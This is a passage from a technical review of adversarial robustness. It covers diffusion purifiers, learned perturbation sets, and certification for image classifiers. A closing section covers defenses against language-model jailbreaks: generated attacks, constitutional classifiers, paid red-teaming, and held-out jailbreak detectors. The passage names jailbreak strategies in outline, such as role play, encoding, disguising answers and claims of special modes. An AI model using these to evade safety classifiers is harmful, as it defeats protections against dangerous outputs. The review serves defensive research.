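Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 40.9% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier and an L∞ budget of 4/255. Du and colleagues measured 22% to 24% on 100 images. Another purifier uses an energy-based model, which gives realistic images low energy, and moves the input towards lower energy in 1,500 small random steps. Its original evaluation used BPDA and reported 54.9% on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues tested their own version of this purifier and measured 49.8% with BPDA, but only 6.1% with exact gradients.

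DiffPure still gives substantial protection, especially against attackers who can't compute gradients. Li and colleagues tried three query-based attacks and one transfer attack on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. DiffPure's accuracy averaged 92.2% under these attacks, compared with 93.9% on clean images.

Evaluation standards still vary. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its purifier with exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 noise draws, as Li and colleagues did. *NADD* (2026) uses the adjoint approximation where it cannot compute full gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes randomness from its purifier and gives the attacker the random seed, which is a stricter test in one respect. It claims an average robust accuracy of 66.23% across L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, but those attacks rely on BPDA. BPDA attacks greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness, so an exact-gradient attack might lower that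 figure considerably.

### Randomness and compression

Even with exact gradients, the attacker can't predict the noise in the final test, so randomness still affects the result. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured this effect by using the same noise in the attack and the test, which makes the purifier a deterministic function that the attacker knows completely. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, fixing the noise lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and BPDA gradients, it lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

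Liu and Wei attribute the difference to gradient masking. When they attacked the same image under two noise seeds, the two perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.08. Perturbations made for one seed left accuracy at 77.4% under another. Averaging over noise draws, as EOT does, helped only a little. The resulting perturbations had a correlation of 0.17 with those made for the seed used in the test. They conclude that EOT is effectively a transfer attack, because it targets the average of many purifiers but is tested against a single one.

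The 48-point drop on CIFAR-10 probably overstates the role of randomness, because the 71.9% comes from an attack that didn't average over noise. With averaging, Liu and Wei measured 59.3%, and the exact-gradient attacks in the table reduced similar purifiers to 42–46%. Against the strongest attacks, randomness may account for only about 20 points.

Whether those points are an illusion is also debatable. A defender can keep the noise secret, which gives real protection against a single attempt. The protection is weaker against an attacker who can submit the same image many times, because each submission gets a new noise draw.

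Liu and Wei explain the remaining robustness by compression. They define a purifier's compression rate for a perturbation η, with the noise held fixed, as

CR = ‖R(x + η) − R(x)‖ / ‖η‖

A rate of 0.25 means that two inputs end up a quarter as far apart as they started. On CIFAR-10, stronger compression went with higher fixed-noise robustness:

| Noise steps | Average compression rate | Robust accuracy, noise fixed |
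|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

Purification moved the images further from the clean originals, raising their average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. With fixed noise, the purifier changes a clean image and its attacked copy substantially, but produces nearly the same output for both. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that purification mostly smooths perturbations and rarely reverses them, so "restoration" is a poor description of what these models do.

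Denoising compresses perturbations more in some directions than in others. In a simplified model where images follow a Gaussian distribution, Liu and Wei show that a denoising step of size h multiplies a perturbation by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance of images in the perturbation's direction. With h = 0.01, a perturbation shrinks by half where the variance is 0.02, but by only 1% where it is 1. Diffusion models similarly remove changes that natural images rarely show and preserve those that resemble natural variation.

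This suggests a limit on how far purification generalises across attack families, because a small rotation or plausible recolouring, unlike pixel noise, may resemble natural variation. The DiffPure figures above don't test this, since they all concern L∞ noise. Dai and colleagues say that existing purifiers do poorly against adversarial images that a generative model makes from scratch, which is consistent with this explanation.

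### Does training on attacks improve a purifier?

Li and colleagues made the closest comparison between a purifier trained only on clean images and one that also learned from attacks. DiffPure assumes that attacked and clean images become almost indistinguishable once it has added noise. At moderate noise levels they remain different, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model to go from a noisy attacked image to the clean original:

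L = E‖n + cₜ · δ − n̂(xₜ, t)‖²

The network n̂ now has to predict the noise n plus a share cₜ of the perturbation δ. Its input xₜ also contains a share of δ that shrinks to zero as t does. The perturbations come from a three-step PGD attack through the diffusion model and the classifier, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

Adding noise first also avoids a problem with learning a direct path from x′ to x. The two images are so close that a network can get a very low loss by copying its input, perturbation included.

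The table compares both purifiers under the exact-gradient attack with an adversarially trained classifier under AutoAttack, all on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuning and the adversarial training used only L∞ noise.

| Attack | DiffPure, clean data only | Fine-tuned on attacks | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 70.7% |
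| L2, budget 1 | 60.8% | 63.3% | 29.0% |
| L1, budget 12 | 44.3% | 49.6% | 8.5% |

Fine-tuning on attacks added 5.5 points of robust accuracy against the norm used in fine-tuning, and 2.5 (L2) and 5.3 points against two norms that weren't. Results vary by about two points between runs, so the L2 gain could be chance. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Li and colleagues made the perturbations without the classifier, robust accuracy averaged 50.1% over the three norms, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure and 53.5% for the full method. Training on perturbations that fool a classifier therefore adds some robustness beyond what training on clean images provides.

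A purifier doesn't need examples of attacks, but its performance depends heavily on training with the right kind of clean images. Du and colleagues trained purifiers on different datasets and used each to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier against the exact-gradient attack. Robust accuracy was 35.5% with a purifier trained on CIFAR-10, 37.9% with one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and 7.7% with one trained on a food dataset.

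The adversarially trained classifier did much better than either purifier against the type of noise it had trained on, but much worse against noise bounded in the other two norms. Learning from clean data therefore protected against a wider range of attacks, at least among types of bounded noise.

Tests on other attack families used attackers who didn't know about the purifier. Amerehi and Healy attacked ImageNet classifiers by altering the strength or alignment of an image's spatial frequencies. They found purification highly effective, but they optimized the attack against the classifier alone. Li and colleagues tested patch-like attacks and attacks made with diffusion models. Their fine-tuned purifier did better than DiffPure, but these attacks weren't adaptive either. Neither study included an adaptive spatial or recolouring attack on two copies of a purifier, one trained only on clean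 images and the other also on noise attacks.

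## Can learned perturbations prepare a classifier for changes it has not seen?

A defender can also leave the input alone and train the classifier in advance to cope with changes. PGD can search for the most harmful version of a change once someone has written a rule for it, as Kaufmann and colleagues did. But nobody can write an exact rule for how a snowstorm changes the look of a street. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the rule from pairs of images in which one is an altered copy of the other. The alterations can be attacks or ordinary changes, and in their experiments they are mostly ordinary ones such as blur, fog and different lighting.

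Wong and Kolter's generator learns only which changes can occur, whereas CDMA learns which perturbations fool classifiers, so its training data depend on an attack algorithm A and a classifier f. Wong and Kolter search for harmful changes later, using fresh gradients from whichever classifier is being trained.

### A set of changes learned from pairs

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a VAE whose networks also receive a second input. Let x be the original image and x̃ its altered copy. An encoder takes both images and outputs a Gaussian distribution q(z | x, x̃) over codes z. A "prior" network takes only x and outputs another Gaussian, p(z | x), with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The decoder g(z, x) turns a code and the original image into an altered image. Training maximises

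E[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL( q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x) )

where E is an average over codes from the encoder. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x̃. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises the encoder for using codes that are improbable given the original image alone.

The learned perturbation set is everything the decoder produces from a ball of codes:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x) ⊙ u, ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

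The budget ε now limits the length of the code u instead of the change in the pixels. A short code might produce a slight blur and a longer one heavy snow, which changes pixels far more than a typical noise budget allows. Wong and Kolter choose ε by encoding every pair in a validation set and taking the largest distance between the encoder's mean and the prior's mean, in units of σ(x). They would rather make the perturbation set too large than too small, since a small one could leave out real changes.

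### What the two theorems guarantee

Wong and Kolter want a learned set to have two properties. The "necessary subset" property requires the set to contain some x′ within a small distance of a real altered image x̃. Otherwise, a search through the set could miss real changes. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires that random codes from the ball give x̃ a high probability on average, which matters when researchers sample from the set instead of searching it.

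They prove that a well-trained CVAE has both properties. For the first, let e be the average squared error when the decoder reconstructs x̃ from the encoder's codes, and let r be a radius that contains a fraction 1 − α of a standard Gaussian's probability. If every code within r had an error above e/(1 − α), the average would exceed e. At least one code within r must therefore have an error of at most e/(1 − α), which is about 1.01e when α = 0.01.

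That code lies near the encoder's mean, while the set is a ball around the prior's mean. The second half of the proof uses the divergence term to bound the distance between them, and finds that a ball of this radius is large enough:

ε = B · r + √(Σ Kᵢ)

Here Kᵢ limits the divergence in dimension i of the code, and B approaches 1 as the divergences approach zero.

The second theorem bounds the average error over random codes from the ball by e/(1 − α) times a constant H. Because H grows exponentially with the divergences and the radius, the bound may be too loose to be informative about a real model. Wong and Kolter don't want the average error to be too small anyway, since a set whose members all resembled one x̃ would have little variety.

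Neither theorem limits how bad the worst member of the set can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function whose average tends to zero while its peak grows without limit. Similarly, a decoder could be accurate on average but produce nonsense for a few codes. Those codes barely affect the average, but a worst-case search during adversarial training can find them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) summarises the theorems as a guarantee that the learned set gives realistic approximations of the true change, a claim that is therefore too strong for adversarial training.

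Both theorems also assume a low loss on the given pair. They don't predict the loss on new images or new kinds of change, so researchers have to measure it.

### How well the sets cover real changes

Wong and Kolter first tested the method on MNIST, using changes they could define exactly. For digits that had been rotated, rescaled and moved, the closest member of the learned set had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for a random member. One altered copy of each training digit was enough to reach about the same accuracy. For noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, the closest member had an error of 0.25 and a random member 0.32, so searching the set hardly helped. The model probably learned this noise poorly because independent noise has little structure for a code to summarise. Adversarial noise has more structure, but a set learned from stored noise attacks may also be poor.

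The 600,000 training pairs for CIFAR-10 came from 12 standard corruptions at their highest severity: four kinds of blur, three of weather and five digital changes such as JPEG compression. On new images with the same corruptions, the closest member of the set had an error of 0.005, and a random member had 0.029. The codes also had a meaningful order, with a ball of radius 5 containing defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but not snow, frost or fog.

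They then trained classifiers in several ways. "Sampling" adds random members of the learned set to the training data. "Latent adversarial training" runs PGD on the code u to find a harmful member and trains on that. The table compares these with training directly on the corrupted images and with methods that use no corrupted images, such as AugMix, which mixes random edits of each training image. The unseen corruptions are Gaussian blur, spatter and a change of colour saturation. The last two columns give accuracy under a PGD search within the learned set, at radii that contain half and three-quarters of the real corruptions.

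| Training method | Clean | 12 training corruptions | 3 unseen corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Sampling | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
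| L2 adversarial training | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| L∞ adversarial training | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

Training with the learned set gave nearly 5 points higher accuracy on the unseen corruptions than training on the corrupted images themselves. The decoder can produce intermediate changes, such as something between fog and blur, and this variety probably helps. But training on the corrupted images had already improved accuracy by 17 points over ordinary training, so most of the total improvement doesn't depend on the generator. The unseen corruptions are also similar to the training ones. Wong and Kolter chose one unseen corruption from each of the three training categories, and Gaussian blur, for example, looks much like defocus blur. They don't report how closely the learned set approximates any of the unseen corruptions.

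Latent adversarial training should do best in the worst-case columns, because the attacker there searches the same set that the method uses. Wong and Kolter acknowledge this and add that robustness to one threat model does not necessarily carry over to another. In their text, they compare 66% for latent adversarial training at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for training on corrupted images, but their table lists the second figure under radius 10.2. The gap at radius 3.9 is 29 points, not 48. A quarter of the real corruptions lie beyond the largest radius they tested.

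### A certificate in the space of codes

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger search would fail. Randomized smoothing does give one, at least with high probability. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a share p of the votes, no shift smaller than

σₙ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution. Wong and Kolter add the noise to the code instead of the pixels. With σₙ = 3.19 and 90% of the votes, the answer is safe for every code within a radius of about 4.1.

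Certification used 10,000 draws per image. With σₙ = 1.22, the classifier was provably correct on 66.1% of images at radius 2.7 and 15.3% at radius 3.9. With σₙ = 3.19, the share at radius 3.9 rose to 39.4%. No model could certify any image at radius 10.2, possibly because the necessary noise produces codes close to the edge of the learned set.

More noise also lowered accuracy on the three unseen corruptions, from 84.2% with the lightest noise (σₙ = 0.84) to 65.0% with the heaviest. The heaviest noise gave the largest certified radius but did worse on these corruptions than ordinary training. Compared with latent adversarial training, the lightest noise was more accurate on the training corruptions, at 92.5%, but almost 6 points less accurate on the unseen ones.

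### Changes of lighting

The second main experiment used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 different lightings. No lighting counts as the original, so the CVAE learned from random pairs of photographs of the same scene. On new scenes, the closest member of the learned set had an error of 0.006, and a random member had an error of 0.049. The classifier's task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic.

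| Training method | Ordinary changes of lighting | Worst case, radius 7.35 | Worst case, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Photographs under all lightings | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Sampling from the learned set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

Here, training on real photographs worked better than training on samples from the learned set in every evaluation. Latent adversarial training had an advantage only in the worst case, and that advantage grew with the radius. A smoothed model was provably correct on 12.4% of pixels at a radius of 7.35, large enough to cover half of the real lighting changes.

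At the full radius of 17, some attacks cast dark shadows that began to hide the objects. The theorems don't prevent this, and an image isn't a fair test if a person can no longer see the material either. The experiment used new scenes but no new kind of change.

### Learning the change without pairs

Paired photographs are hard to collect for weather, since a photographer would have to return to the same scene in sun and in snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, use unpaired translation. Their generator G(x, δ) takes an image x and a short vector δ that sets, for example, how much snow to add. They train it with MUNIT, an image-translation system that separates an image's content from its conditions. The classifier, with weights w, then minimises

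E[ max over δ in Δ of J( G(x, δ), y; w ) ]

where J is the classifier's loss and Δ is the set of allowed vectors. This is adversarial training with a learned rule in place of added noise.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Robey and colleagues try three approximations. One draws several random vectors and keeps the most harmful, another follows the gradient, and the last trains on every random draw. The table shows some of their results, using the best of the methods they tested in each case. Each figure is the accuracy on images with the named change.

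| What was new in the test | Change | Ordinary training | With the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Heaviest snow on road signs | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Severity | Heaviest haze on road signs | 47.5% | 70.1% |
| Image classes | Brightness, ImageNet | 26.9% | 53.0% |
| Image classes | Fog, ImageNet | 8.7% | 24.6% |
| Combination | Brighter with less contrast, ImageNet | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| Combination | Brighter with snow, ImageNet | 53.3% | 58.3% |
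| Dataset | Background colour, from digits to Japanese characters | 47.9% | 89.3% |
| Dataset | Darkness, from one set of road signs to another | 47.6% | 73.0% |
| Dataset | Snow, from ImageNet to road signs | 52.0% | 62.2% |

In the severity tests, the generator learned from mild snow or haze. The ordinary classifier also had labelled examples of the mild version, which gave it an advantage, but it still did worse. The combination tests address a problem that came up with Tramèr and Boneh's attacks, where separate examples of noise and rotation include no images with both. Robey and colleagues apply one learned generator to the output of another, which produces the missing combinations without new data.

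A generator reused on another dataset improves accuracy less than one trained on that dataset. On road signs in snow, accuracy was 52.0% with ordinary training, 62.2% with the snow generator from ImageNet, and 74.5% with a generator trained on snowy road signs. The ImageNet generator therefore provided a little under half of the gain from the road-sign generator.

The comparison with AugMix is less reliable. AugMix beat the learned model on fog (29.1%), but on snow, brightness and contrast it scored between 0.6% and 1.1%. Random guessing among the 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong in those runs.

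The results depend on how good the generator is. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one generator at different points in its training. The earliest produced random noise and barely helped the classifier, and later copies helped more. They acknowledge that a learned model is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately. A generator trained on unpaired data might also change what a road sign means when it adds snow, a risk that Wong and Kolter's method avoids.

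In each of these tests, the classifier faced a type of change that the generator had learned, either in a stronger form, on other images, or combined with another learned change. A snow generator could prepare a classifier for rain only if snow and rain happened to disturb the same features.

### Training on whatever an image generator can vary

A generator trained on varied photographs already represents many kinds of change. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses such a generator to prepare a classifier for attacks it hasn't seen. Unlike *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, which has the same lead author, it doesn't train a network to attack. The generator is StyleGAN, a GAN trained on ordinary images. Its "style" variables control broad features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and its "noise" variables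 control fine detail.

The attack starts from an ordinary generated image and takes small gradient steps in the style or noise variables until the classifier errs:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − a · sign( ∇ₛ J(F(g(sₜ, η)), c) )

Here s is the style, η the noise, g the generator, F the classifier and a the step size. The target c is the class to which F initially assigned the lowest probability. The noise variables follow the same rule. The researchers don't limit the change in pixels, but they keep only images that fool the classifier in fewer than ten steps. Crowd workers' majority labels matched the intended class for 99.2% of a sample of 4,800 adversarial images, so the changes rarely altered what the picture showed.

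The classifier, which sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, then trains on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The table compares it with classifiers trained on four other attacks. The perceptual attack limits the change in a network's features instead of in the pixels. Bold figures show each classifier's accuracy under the attack used to train it.

| Training attack | Clean images | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual | StyleGAN |
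|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% | **78.4%** |
| PGD | 81.2% | **56.7%** | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 3.1% | **66.0%** | 4.1% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | **60.7%** | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | **30.1%** | 18.3% |

This experiment tests the classifier on attack families withheld from training and compares the results with training on the attack itself, a comparison that most studies of restorers lack. Accuracy was lower after StyleGAN training than after training on the attack itself, by 17 points against PGD, 18 against spatial distortion, 8 against recolouring and 1 against the perceptual attack. Training on PGD, spatial distortion or recolouring alone gave almost no protection against the other families, except that PGD training gave some protection against recolouring.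 StyleGAN training also raised clean accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%.

Its lead over perceptual training shrinks from 5.6 to 3.5 percentage points when both methods are compared on the same unseen attacks. The paper reports averages over unseen attacks of 42.1% for this method and 36.5% for perceptual training, but each average covers a different set, and the one for perceptual training includes the StyleGAN attack. On the three attacks that neither method trained on, the averages are 46.5% and 43.0%.

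Poursaeed and colleagues don't state the budgets of the four outside attacks or how well an undefended classifier does against them. A weak attack can make any defence look good, as Kang and colleagues warned, so the absolute figures mean little. Comparisons between rows are more informative, provided every classifier faced the same attacks at the same strength.

Recolouring was also only partly unseen. The classifier never trained on Laidlaw and Feizi's recolouring attack, but some of StyleGAN's layers mainly control colour, so the classifier had still trained on many harmful changes of colour. That may be why withholding recolouring hurt the classifier less than withholding spatial distortion or noise. The range of changes in training comes from variation among clean photographs, much as it does in purification, and the adversarial search finds the variation that the classifier handles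 badly. It would be harder to prepare a classifier in this way for changes that photographs rarely show.

### Beyond the learned set

A guarantee for a learned set has the form of an implication. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) writes it as

x ∈ S(x̄) ⟹ C(x) = ȳ

where x̄ is a given image, ȳ its label and C the classifier. The paper uses formal verification to check this for sets that a generative model defines. If x is outside the set, the implication holds whatever the classifier answers, so a proof gives no information about such inputs.

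Poursaeed and colleagues show that a robustness certificate can offer little protection against changes it doesn't cover. They tested a classifier certified against L2 noise on 800 StyleGAN attacks. It correctly classified 63.1% of clean images, 37.8% of the attacks that changed fine detail and 21.7% of those that changed style. These results don't contradict the certificate, because it covered only L2 noise.

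A certificate for a learned set may not cover even the real changes the set was built for. The necessary subset property requires only that the set contain something close to a real corrupted image. Wong and Kolter's average error on CIFAR-10 was 0.005. If that is a mean squared error on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, it equals an L2 distance of about 4 over the image's 3,072 values. Li and colleagues attacked the same dataset with an L2 limit of 1, so the gap between the real image and its nearest approximation is large enough to contain an adversarial perturbation. Natural corruption is unlikely to produce such a perturbation, but an attacker might.

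Doing well on natural changes also doesn't prove that a classifier can withstand a worst-case search. After training on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Wong and Kolter's classifier correctly labeled 87.7% of images with ordinary corruptions, but only 17.8% when PGD chose the corruption at radius 10.2. For lighting, the figures were 45.2% and 27.1%. In both cases the attacker used the same general kind of change as the training data. Robey and colleagues measured accuracy only on fixed collections of images, with no attacker. They also found that random sampling usually prepared classifiers better than gradient search, the opposite of the usual finding for pixel noise. Training on the hardest cases may therefore be a poor way to prepare for typical ones. On brighter pictures of house numbers, for example, going from 1 gradient step to 10 lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 75.7%.

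Training on pixel noise sometimes makes a classifier more accurate on natural changes. In Wong and Kolter's experiment, this training raised accuracy on the three unseen corruptions from 68.1% to between 80% and 83%. In Robey and colleagues' test with coloured backgrounds, it made no difference for Japanese characters and lowered accuracy on handwritten letters from 63.5% to 49.3%. Neither study reports attacking its own classifiers with pixel noise, so apart from the StyleGAN result, it is still unknown whether training on learned natural changes protects against PGD.

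### Recent work on threat models

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that progress on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, has plateaued. Researchers are interested in other threat models partly because even the standard one remains unsolved.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) argues that strong adversarial training makes features smoother but less able to separate similar classes, while weak training does the reverse, so one ordinary network has to trade one off against the other. To handle attacks of different strengths, it proposes a network that shares most of its representation across strengths and adjusts the rest to the threat level. This could replace several specialised classifiers, but the threat level describes only how strong an attack is, not what kind of change it makes.

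*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) distinguishes robustness to several attacks known in advance from robustness to unforeseen ones. It notes that an earlier study of sequential adaptation treated different algorithms under one L∞ limit as new attacks, though they are variants within a single family. Its method covers sequences that include attacks outside the usual norms. It trains the initial classifier so that later fine-tuning works better, then updates the classifier as each new attack appears. The defender no longer has to predict the next family but must recognise it and obtain examples before the classifier can adapt.

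## Do generated attacks help language models resist new ones?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers reword those requests until a model answers. A rewording that works is called a jailbreak. The plain request corresponds to the clean input, and the reworded version corresponds to the adversarial example. The model should refuse both.

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can replace a token but can't shift it by 0.01, as they could a pixel's value. Counting the altered tokens doesn't show whether the request is still the same, because a jailbreak may wrap pages of text around a one-line request. The meaning has to stay the same, and researchers can only check that indirectly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent altered requests to a model without safeguards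 and dropped any whose answer no longer overlapped enough with the answer to the original.

Attacks on language models have no budget to define a family, so a family is instead a strategy of wording, such as giving the model a role to play or writing the request in code. Changing the role produces a variant of the same strategy. Variants and new strategies are harder to tell apart than pixel noise and rotation, because nobody can write down the set of all role-play prompts. The pretraining data of a language model that writes attacks also probably described many strategies, and may have included one that is new to the defence.

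### Multiplying a few observed attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no fixed defence would stop every jailbreak, and tests how well a developer could block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. Each defence received a few successful attacks from each of six published strategies. A language model then summarised the strategy behind an example and wrote attacks in the same style for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The example takes the place of the attack algorithm A in p(x′ | x, A, f).

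The best of five defences was a fine-tuned guard, a separate language model that screens each prompt and can block it. It was trained on the observed attacks, the generated ones and harmless conversations. With one observed example per strategy, this defence cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same form, and by 93.6% on altered forms, such as a different encoding or a longer prompt. Refusals of harmless queries barely rose.

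The altered forms, which Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution", are all variants of strategies in the training data. One variant adds encoded text to a strategy that originally had none, but encoding was one of the other five strategies, so the guard had been trained on both. Peng and colleagues did not train the guard on five strategies and test it on the sixth.

Another defence checked text against patterns written from the same examples. It also did well on attacks of the original form, but its performance dropped more on the variants, probably because it depended on particular wording.

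The number of generated attacks made a large difference. When the training set included none, attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned guard 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered forms. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues repeated examples in the smaller training sets to make all the sets the same size, so the improvement must come from the variety of the generated attacks. The choice of generator mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest lowered the success rate by about 40%, and some models in between did not fit the trend.

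This is good evidence that generated attacks help a defence recognise new versions of a known strategy. But someone has to notice the strategy first, and Peng and colleagues warn that responding quickly may not be enough when a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

### Describing the harm instead of the attack

Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic and including three of the same researchers, generated their training data from a description of the harm. This was a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics, and a language model wrote requests and answers on those topics. The researchers then varied this text by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, singly and in combination. They also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.

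They trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as it is written and can stop the model partway. A jailbreak succeeds only if it produces a harmful answer, so the output classifier, like an image purifier, doesn't need to recognise the attack strategy. To get past it, an attacker has to disguise the answer as well as the prompt.

Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the classifiers for chemical weapons on 5,681 attacks built from techniques and transformations missing from the training data. The model blocked about 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

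The test set mixes new ways of transforming text with some jailbreaks described as entirely novel, and the 95% figure covers both. If the novel jailbreaks made up less than 5% of the set, they could all have succeeded without changing that figure much.

The output classifier did better on these attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The requests were new, but the answers could still resemble the classifier's training data. The attacks also tended to make the model's answers worse, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. Some of the success against unfamiliar attacks may therefore come from recognising harmful answers.

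Robustness generally improved with more training data and more kinds of transformation. Training the language model itself to refuse successful attacks was less promising. In preliminary experiments, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

### Paying people to find new strategies

Human attackers provide a harder test because they can invent strategies. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a domain. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the early system they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use.

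In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, found two kinds of attack that could get past a later system with separate input and output classifiers. They describe the weaknesses as novel, but one kind of attack disguises the answer, and Sharma and colleagues had already trained their input classifier to block attempts to do that. Some of the failures may therefore have come from new variants of a strategy the developers had anticipated.

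Cunningham and colleagues responded by switching to a single classifier that evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. They gave the whole exchange to an existing type of input classifier and used no special training for this. So the improvement did not depend on generating examples of the new attacks.

They then reduced the system's computation by using a fast classifier to choose which exchanges a slower one checks. The production version also uses the protected model's internal activations. The table gives the results of paid attacks on each system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

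| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

No attack on the production version obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. This version also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

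The differences between the last three systems could easily be due to chance. At the two-stage version's rate, attackers would be expected to find 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. Even at the rate of the system with separate classifiers, they would have about a 12% chance of finding no more than one, if attempts were independent. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the payments and questions partway through the series. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

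These rates cover both new strategies and variants of known ones, since the attackers were free to try either. So the results are relevant to new strategies, but they don't show how much less protection the classifiers give against new strategies than against variants of known ones.

### Withholding a strategy

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used for classifying text, to detect jailbreaks. They trained it on all but one type of jailbreak and tested it on the withheld type, repeating this for five types. The detector caught between 92% and 100% of the withheld attacks, compared with about 98% in an ordinary test where training included every type.

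Three of the five types are prompts that claim some special mode or privilege, so withholding one of them left two similar types in the training data. Each of the three is therefore closer to a variant than to a new strategy. The detector did worst on appeals to ethics, which Hawkins and colleagues consider the most distinct strategy in their data. They conclude that detection gets harder as a strategy becomes more distinct, but five types is a small sample for that conclusion.

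Their labels are also uncertain. Classifiers with a little over 80% accuracy labelled much of the data, so some examples of a "withheld" type may have stayed in the training set.

Another problem is that a detector can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only harmless e-mails, that is enough to tell them apart. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. For one model, the chance that a detector scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt was 99.6% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 91.2% when he withheld each test dataset entirely from training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

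Fomin withheld datasets rather than strategies, so the drop reflects both new formatting and any new strategies in each dataset. It still casts doubt on tests that withhold a strategy but train on other attacks from the same source. Hawkins and colleagues took their withheld attacks from the same collections as their training data, which may have made those attacks easier to detect.

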